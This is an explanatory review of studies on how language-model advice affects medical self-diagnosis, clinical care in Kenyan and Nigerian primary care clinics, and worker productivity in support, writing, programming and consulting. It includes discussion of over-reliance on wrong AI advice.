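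The comparison with the models alone may be somewhat unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on a list drawn up by doctors, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that names four or five has more chances of a match. This difference can't explain why participants with a language model did worse than the group without one, since everyone in the trial answered the same question.

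For a real patient, choosing the right kind of care matters more than naming the disease. Using a language model made no detectable difference to this choice. Participants in all groups chose correctly about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, so they could help less with this choice than with naming the disease. People who were ill might also have described their symptoms more carefully than participants who were paid £2.25 to imagine them.

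Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could badly overestimate how much it would help real ones.

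All three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in response to a study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. That study reported that the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that it made the model choose one of four options and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They therefore compared the models' answers to exam-style questions with their answers to messages written the way a patient might write them.

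Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that an exam can make a model look less useful than it is, whereas Bean and colleagues found that giving a model the full scenario made it look more useful. Both can be true, because a chatbot may give better advice when it can ask questions, and a worried person may still leave out a symptom or fixate on the wrong suggestion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only the effect of letting the chatbot ask questions, since no patients or other members of the public took part.

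## What happens when language-model advice reaches working clinics?

In a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians who received language-model advice wrote better notes, but their patients did not clearly do better over the next two weeks. In a Nigerian study, academic reviewers who read the records thought AI advice had improved the care plans, while physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

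Trials with written cases give the clinician a finished description of the patient. In a clinic, someone has to ask the right questions, examine the patient and type up the findings before a language model can help. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, October 2026) still described the effects on clinical decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain.

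### Fewer errors in the notes

The Kenyan studies tested AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o by Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. AI Consult checks the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem. Yellow means it has advice, which the officer can open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

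From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from this period. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After an introductory month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 49%, compared with 57%).

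The panel could judge only what the officers wrote. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who has always asked about allergies might start recording the answer only when the AI prompts for it, and would then seem to make fewer mistakes. Two of OpenAI's models also graded the records, and their grades showed even larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this might be because a language model had also checked the notes as the officers wrote them.

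OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physicians on the panel. The panel's blinding limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the ratings, but that involvement makes an independent trial more valuable. The study also provides little evidence about patients' health. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

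### A higher failure rate that became a lower one

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by something like a missed diagnosis. The physicians who decided which cases counted as treatment failures did not know whether the officer had used AI.

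Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which at such low failure rates means about 23% fewer failures in the AI group. The AI group therefore did slightly worse in the raw figures and better after adjustment, but neither difference was statistically significant.

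Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, an imbalance like this can hide a benefit. In the following invented example, AI lowers the failure rate in both clinics but appears to raise it overall.

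| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 24 of 800 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 800 (1.5%) | 2 of 200 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

Most of the AI patients went to clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without AI. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the real trial because it accounts for such differences. It is still imprecise because the trial had only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers.

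The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be. Michigan Public's news story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) also makes the result sound firmer than it is. It reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

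The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A halving would have been remarkable for a tool that only comments on notes, and the confidence interval just excludes it. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers' estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Their central estimate is five fewer, and even that would be worth having from a tool that costs four US cents per patient to run. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

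### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The notes did improve. An expert panel read 2,000 records from the trial, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that outcomes may not have improved to match because many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did. A patient given a needless antibiotic for a cold, for example, will probably be well within 14 days. Treating high blood pressure correctly may prevent a stroke, but that benefit would come years later.

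Patients' behaviour can also be a poor measure of the quality of care. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted a prescription and went elsewhere when the officer rightly refused. If AI advice leads officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary drugs, more patients may seek treatment elsewhere even though their care has improved.

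Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. AI Consult let officers copy suggested text into the record, so a note could become more complete even if the officer asked the same questions and did the same examination. The trial also measured some specific decisions, which differed little between the groups. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever in the AI group and 79% in the group without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with AI and 5.5% without it. The fever comparison covers only 315 patients, but the blood-pressure comparison covers more than 5,500, enough to detect a large improvement.

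AI Consult clearly changes care in some cases. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Agweyu and colleagues consider the panel's ratings strong evidence that the quality of care improved. But the measured decisions changed little, so it seems more likely that care improved in some cases and that a good part of the average gain in ratings came from the writing.

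### How officers responded to red alerts

Another possible reason patients did no better is that officers ignored good advice from AI Consult. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

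Officers had partly followed the advice in 487 of the 716 responses the panel considered unjustified, so that figure doesn't mean they usually rejected good advice. The panel approved of 180 of the 195 responses in which officers followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 in which they followed it partly, and 18 of the 232 in which they didn't follow it. Agweyu and colleagues also give counts for each step, which show how officers responded to good and bad advice.

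| Panel's opinion of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Officers completely rejected 22% of the safe advice, which is a more meaningful sign of under-reliance than the 71.6% figure. Even 22% may be too high, because advice can be appropriate when the officer's own plan isn't wrong. But some officers who partly followed advice may have left out the part that mattered. A single alert could include recommendations to record a missing temperature, order another test and change the drug, and the counts don't show which of these an officer accepted. The panel also worked from the records, while the officer might have known that the patient had already refused the test.

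Officers could tell safe advice from unsafe advice to some extent, rejecting 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. But they fully followed about a fifth of each. The sample includes only cases in which the AI raised its most serious warning, so it can't show what officers did when the AI missed a problem and gave them a green light.

An earlier version of AI Consult seemed to produce a much worse pattern, in which officers acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. These figures come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice from GPT-4o.

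Inertia may explain much of this difference. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of the visits. Agweyu and colleagues checked the most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen. An officer who leaves the plan alone after such advice counts as following harmful advice, but would have counted as ignoring beneficial advice if the AI had pointed out the mistake. Officers who rarely changed anything would therefore seem to prefer bad advice, even if they had no such preference.

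Officers have to notice advice before they can judge it. They clicked the button for the 2024 version in only 47% of consultations. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes what seems to be a similar pattern in an emergency medicine trial, where tired doctors stopped clicking on an accurate AI.

The newer AI Consult runs automatically, but its warnings had little effect at first. Penda also ran the tool silently for some officers, recording its advice without showing it to them. At the start of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see it. After Penda made the software faster and coached its staff, the rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

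During the introductory month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the officer had seen them.

### Physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker first saw the patient and wrote a care plan. A large language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. Each patient therefore had two plans from the same health worker, one from before the advice and one from after. A physician also examined every patient, so the researchers did not have to rely only on records.

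Neither plan affected the patient's treatment, because an on-site physician saw the patient next, made an independent diagnosis and provided the care. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which. A software error meant that physicians always saw the unassisted plan first until late February, so the ratings come only from the 491 later visits. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom the physician had not chosen to test.

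The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving it. But the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points, while tests that the physicians considered useless became slightly more common.

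The laboratory results were mixed. The table shows how many patients each plan would have tested, leaving out those with missing results.

| Patients | Health worker alone | Health worker after advice | On-site physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With malaria (15) | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Without malaria (560) | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| With urinary infection (15) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Without urinary infection (339) | 25 | 38 | 11 |
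| With anaemia (49) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Without anaemia (400) | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The advice prevented some unnecessary malaria tests, but it led to 23 more anaemia tests on patients without anaemia and found only one more patient who had it. One patient with malaria went untested despite good advice. The advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

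The physicians were also an imperfect standard, since they ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia. Agreement with them is still informative because they had questioned and examined the patients themselves.

### Why reviewers of the records were kinder

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to review the records of 59 patients. These reviewers saw both of the health worker's plans, the on-site physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patients. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after the AI's advice. For the same patients, the share in which the on-site physicians found errors was only 4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers picked these patients because the on-site physician had considered the first plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently,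 so the results don't apply to patients in general.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The AI often flagged it, even though its instructions listed it as a low priority, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for the extra care than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right.

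A reviewer also can't easily see what a health worker failed to ask. Suppose a woman has pain when urinating, but the health worker doesn't ask about it and records only a fever. The AI suggests a plan that fits a fever, and a reviewer who reads the same note will probably approve it. A physician who asks about her other symptoms will see that the plan misses the cause. The academic reviewers in Nigeria could partly avoid this problem because they could read the physician's notes, while the panel in the study by Korom and colleagues had only the officer's record.

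Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing information mattered by giving the AI the physician's description of each patient together with the health worker's plan. The AI's laboratory test recommendations moved somewhat closer to the physician's decisions, but its drug recommendations barely changed. Incomplete notes therefore explain only a small part of the problem, unless the physicians' own notes also left out important details.

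### Choosing which advice to follow

The AI made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

The overall figure combines kinds of advice that health workers followed at different rates. The table shows the share of recommendations they followed for each kind, calculated from the averages that Abaluck and colleagues report. "Helpful" means closer to the physician's plan, and "unhelpful" means further from it.

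| Kind of recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

The health workers were much better at judging recommendations about drugs and advice to patients than the totals suggest, but they were poor at judging recommendations about tests, which were the most likely to be unhelpful. These figures depend on GPT-5, which the researchers used to classify the recommendations and decide whether health workers had followed them.

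Following more of the advice would not necessarily have helped. If the health workers had accepted every recommendation about prescriptions, helpful changes would have outnumbered unhelpful ones by about 6 per 100 patients. When they chose for themselves, the difference was about 10. For laboratory tests, their own choices led to 4 more unhelpful changes than helpful ones per 100 patients, and accepting everything would have raised that to about 12. These figures give every recommendation equal weight, although a wrong drug can matter far more than an unnecessary test. But they suggest that persuading these health workers to trust the AI more would have made their prescriptions and test orders less like the physicians'.

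## How much does generative AI help at work, and whom?

Generative AI has made people considerably faster at customer support, short pieces of writing and programming, and less skilled or less experienced workers have usually gained the most. The effects on whole jobs are much smaller. In an experiment across 66 large firms, office workers who got an AI tool spent a little over an hour less on email each week. Danish records up to the end of 2024 show no effect of chatbot use on workers' pay or hours.

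### 5,172 customer-support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence from a real workplace. It covers 5,172 people, most of them outside the US, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI tool read each conversation and suggested replies that only the worker could see. The worker could send, edit or ignore them. The tool used an OpenAI GPT model that predated ChatGPT. The tool's developer had trained the model further on the company's past chats, labeled to show which came from top performers.

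The company gave the tool to 1,636 of the workers, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each needed a three-hour training session and there were only two trainers, so people on the same team started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results with the change among those who didn't yet have the tool. Access raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 0.30, from an average of 1.97, an increase of 15% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 19%). Workers finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once, while the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction barely changed on average.

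The interval understates the uncertainty, because managers rather than chance decided who got the tool. A simpler comparison, which doesn't track individual workers or adjust for their growing experience, gives a gain of 24%. Managers might also have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. When the researchers used the date a worker's team started using the tool instead of the date the worker did, the estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems per hour, or about 28%. Favouritism doesn't seem to have inflated the main result, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

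The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New workers learned the job faster. With two months' experience and the tool, they did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool passed on the habits of the best workers. The best workers themselves had little to learn from it, and may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better ones.

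Luck in the earlier performance figures could explain part of this pattern, as with the radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues. A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba avoids this problem, because such luck affects both groups equally. The experiment tested an AI assistant for customer-service workers that Alibaba had built in 2023 on its own Qwen language models. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers with the assistant finished chats faster and received higher ratings, while customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. But among the fifth of workers with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back, so the loss of quality among the best workers seems to be real. These workers were handling several chats at once, and using the assistant led them to spend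 longer away from each one.

### Following the suggestions

At the American company, the AI firm counted a worker as following a suggestion if she copied it or typed something very similar. By that measure, workers followed 38% of suggestions on average. Productivity rose by about 10% even among workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25% among those who followed the most.

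This doesn't show that the others would have gained 25% by following more suggestions. Suppose the tool's replies save a novice ten minutes per chat and a veteran only two. The novice has more reason to use them, so she will follow more suggestions and gain more, but the veteran wouldn't get the same gain by following as many. Workers who follow more suggestions may also be improving for other reasons. The measure is also imprecise, because it counts a worker who would have written the same reply anyway as having followed the advice.

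Workers followed more suggestions over time, especially those who had followed few at first. Workers with more than a year's experience initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the gap had closed after five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that sceptical workers came to find the suggestions useful. The suggestions don't seem to have improved much, since workers who joined later gained about as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier.

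The most skilled workers increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though they gained little speed and lost some quality. The researchers acknowledge that these workers may have relied on the tool too much. The data can't show whether they did, because nobody recorded which suggestions were good or what the workers would have written without them.

### When the tool went down

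The AI tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which allowed the researchers to see how workers managed without it. During these outages, workers who had used the tool for one month handled chats only slightly faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed many suggestions from the start showed this improvement, which suggests that they had learned from the suggestions and were not just copying them.

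The evidence is fairly weak, though. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the tool arrived, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working. Workers are unlikely to be faster without a useful tool than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem.

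### Writing, programming and product ideas

Experiments with assigned tasks can measure quality more directly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, a randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced professionals graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

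People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Access to ChatGPT cut this by about 11 minutes, or 40% (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 14 minutes). Grades rose by 0.41 standard deviations (0.23 to 0.59), from about 3.8 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The weakest writers improved most. Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41), but with it the correlation fell to 0.14.

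The gap narrowed partly because many people submitted text that ChatGPT had largely written. A third of those given access said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they spent only about three minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and most of the changes were superficial. People who spent longer editing got no better grades. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output did, so by this measure there was no complementarity between person and AI.

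Submitting the draft unedited was often sensible in this experiment, because participants earned more for good grades and editing didn't improve their grades. But the tasks called for clear, generic prose and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. A person who submits a real report unedited could easily send out a mistake. In another 2023 experiment, management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem beyond its abilities.

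*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined experiments on software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested how to complete the code they were typing. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10.3 points, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%), though results differed between the companies. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, some experienced developers took longer with AI.

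AI can also substitute for some of what a colleague provides. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) asked 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to spend a day developing a product idea for their own business unit. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a language model from the GPT-4 generation. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

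People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals. The proposals improved mainly because people had better ideas to start with. AI helped much less with picking the best of those ideas.

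### From tasks to hours and pay

Outside single-task experiments, workers decide for themselves when to use AI. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft.

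Over six months, workers with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. For those who used it in more than half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time the average worker had spent on email. The larger estimate assumes that only these regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. Workers with Copilot may have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but they spent as long in meetings as before. Shortening a meeting, unlike changing how one handles email, requires other people's cooperation. The researchers tracked how people used the software but not what they wrote, so they can't say whether the work got better.

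Workers with a Copilot licence used it in 41% of the weeks on average, but the average was 6% at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use far better than the kind of work she did.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched the answers to official records. All the workers were in occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, such as customer support, law and software development. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, people who used chatbots had seen no more change in earnings or hours than people who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and the researchers found no effect even among daily users.

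These results are compatible with large effects on individual tasks. Suppose a worker spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested. If she uses AI for half of that writing, and it cuts the time she needs by 40%, she saves 48 minutes, or 2% of her week. Even if her employer raised her pay by the full 2%, the Danish study could barely detect the increase.

Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work. Some of that work was new, such as checking what the AI had written or drawing up rules for its use.

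Pay might not rise even when a worker gets much more done. Support workers at the company studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues earned bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour, and their managers thought the AI tool had probably raised those bonuses. But the managers also said companies commonly raise the targets when too many people reach them. The company could in principle have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours, and the gain would then have gone to the company or its customers.

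The Danish comparison isn't randomised, so chatbot users may have differed from other workers in ways that hid a small effect. Earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, which is one sign that some users benefited. These users were too few to affect the average, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

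### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task itself while a worker supervises it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024, covering 647 customer-service workers and more than 680,000 chats. For a randomly chosen group of workers, an agent based on a language model talked directly to customers with standard problems. These workers could take over at any point, and software prompted them to do so when it detected trouble. They still handled all other chats themselves.

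The standard chats became 17% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Ratings for the other chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Since standard chats made up only about 6% of the total, chats overall became only 3% shorter, with no detectable change in quality.

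The table compares the chats that the agent started with similar chats that a person handled from beginning to end.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating | Change in customers who came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | none detected |
| Software called in the worker for a technical problem | 44% | +19% | none detected | none detected |
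| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points |
| Software called in the worker because the customer was upset | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

Workers seem to have been good at rescuing chats when the agent had reached the limits of its abilities, but poor at it when the customer was already annoyed. Wang and colleagues argue that workers took over from the agent too late when customers were annoyed, and then made less effort, sending fewer messages and replying more slowly. But the comparison is unfair to these workers, because the researchers could match chats on things like the type of problem and the customer's history, but not on whether the customer would lose patience. Some of these customers would have been angry with a person too, so part of the fall in ratings probably has nothing to do with the agent or the timing of the takeover.

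Programming agents have had much larger effects on output, at least at the first stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers, counting their "commits", or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work in conversation with the developer and 180% with agents that work autonomously. These figures may be somewhat too high, since a developer might start using an agent just as she begins a busy project.

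The gains were much smaller by the time the software reached its users. The number of new apps in app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use did not increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that still depend on people. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the work of releasing an app, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, in line with a 180% increase. The whole job then takes 81% as long, so a team can release only about 24% more apps. Total use may still not rise if people don't want more apps.

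### What the older estimates still tell us

The 26% gain for developers comes from tools that complete lines of code, and work by Demirer and colleagues suggests that later tools have a much larger effect on how much code people write. The 15% gain in customer support comes from a model older than ChatGPT, and the 40% time saving on writing comes from GPT-3.5. None of these figures is a good estimate of how much a late-2026 system would help with the same task.

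The finding that weaker workers gain most may not carry over to AI agents either. It makes sense when AI supplies a reply or draft that a novice couldn't have written. But when an agent does most of the work and the person must instruct it and catch its mistakes, experienced people may gain more because they know what a good result looks like.

The reasons gains on a task don't fully reach the finished product will probably stay true for longer, because they depend more on meetings, reviews and customer demand than on the model. However, firms can reorganise these things over time, and Dillon and colleagues studied Copilot in its first year, when the typical participant had only one close colleague with access to it. The Danish records end in December 2024, before autonomous coding agents came into wide use, so they can't show whether such agents have affected pay or hours.

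## When does AI advice make people's work worse?

AI advice does the most harm when it is wrong but convincing and people would have done well without it. In a 2023 experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a misleading business case chose the right strategy less often than colleagues who worked alone. AI tools also slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

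### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short lesson in how to use it.

About half the consultants planned a new shoe for a neglected market, from the first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. Consultants who had done worse on a similar assignment without AI improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those who had done better, according to HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). But GPT-4 also made the consultants' ideas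 41% less diverse, according to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment.

The other half advised a fictional company, Kleding, on which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. This case had one right answer, and consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to find it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
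| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Average grade for shoe tasks (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Right brand chosen in the Kleding case | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Time spent on the Kleding case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Grade for how well they argued (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two AI groups, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than consultants achieved without AI, a relative drop of 23%. This is why some accounts of the study give the loss as 19% and others as 23%.

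Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, so a consultant can't judge how well GPT-4 will do a task from how difficult she finds it. The boundary also moves as models improve, so we can't infer which tasks are hard for the models of late 2026 from GPT-4's difficulty with the Kleding case in 2023.

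### Better argued but wrong

The researchers adapted the Kleding case from those BCG uses in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. In an invented example, the figures might show one brand growing fastest, while a manager says in an interview that the growth came from one large order that the customer won't repeat. The researchers tested and revised the case several times to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant only gave it the instructions and files.

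Consultants with GPT-4 made better arguments for their recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The graders did not know which brand was the right choice. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. A recommendation based only on the spreadsheet can cite accurate figures and follow logically from them, but still be wrong because it ignores the interviews. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. A manager who read only the final recommendation would have been even less likely to notice the mistake.

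The lesson took about 30 minutes. Candelon and colleagues say that consultants learned how to write good prompts, saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and were warned not to rely on it heavily for such problems. They then did worse than consultants who had GPT-4 but no lesson. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the warning helped. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the lesson made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. That would fit with the trained consultants spending about five minutes less on the case than the untrained group, though they might have worked faster because they had become better at prompting.

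### Was this over-reliance?

Without AI, 84% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4 and no lesson, 71% did, so GPT-4 led at least 13 in 100 consultants to give a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. That is about one in six of those who would have been right alone. Among consultants who had the lesson, it was nearly three in ten. The true shares could be higher, because GPT-4 may also have helped a few consultants who would have been wrong alone. Still, most consultants with GPT-4 got the case right, even though the researchers had designed the case to mislead them.

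It is harder to say whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. Their trust was reasonable if GPT-4 was usually more accurate than they were, even though it was wrong in this case. The experiment can't show how reliable GPT-4 was on ordinary cases, because the researchers picked a single case on which it would fail.

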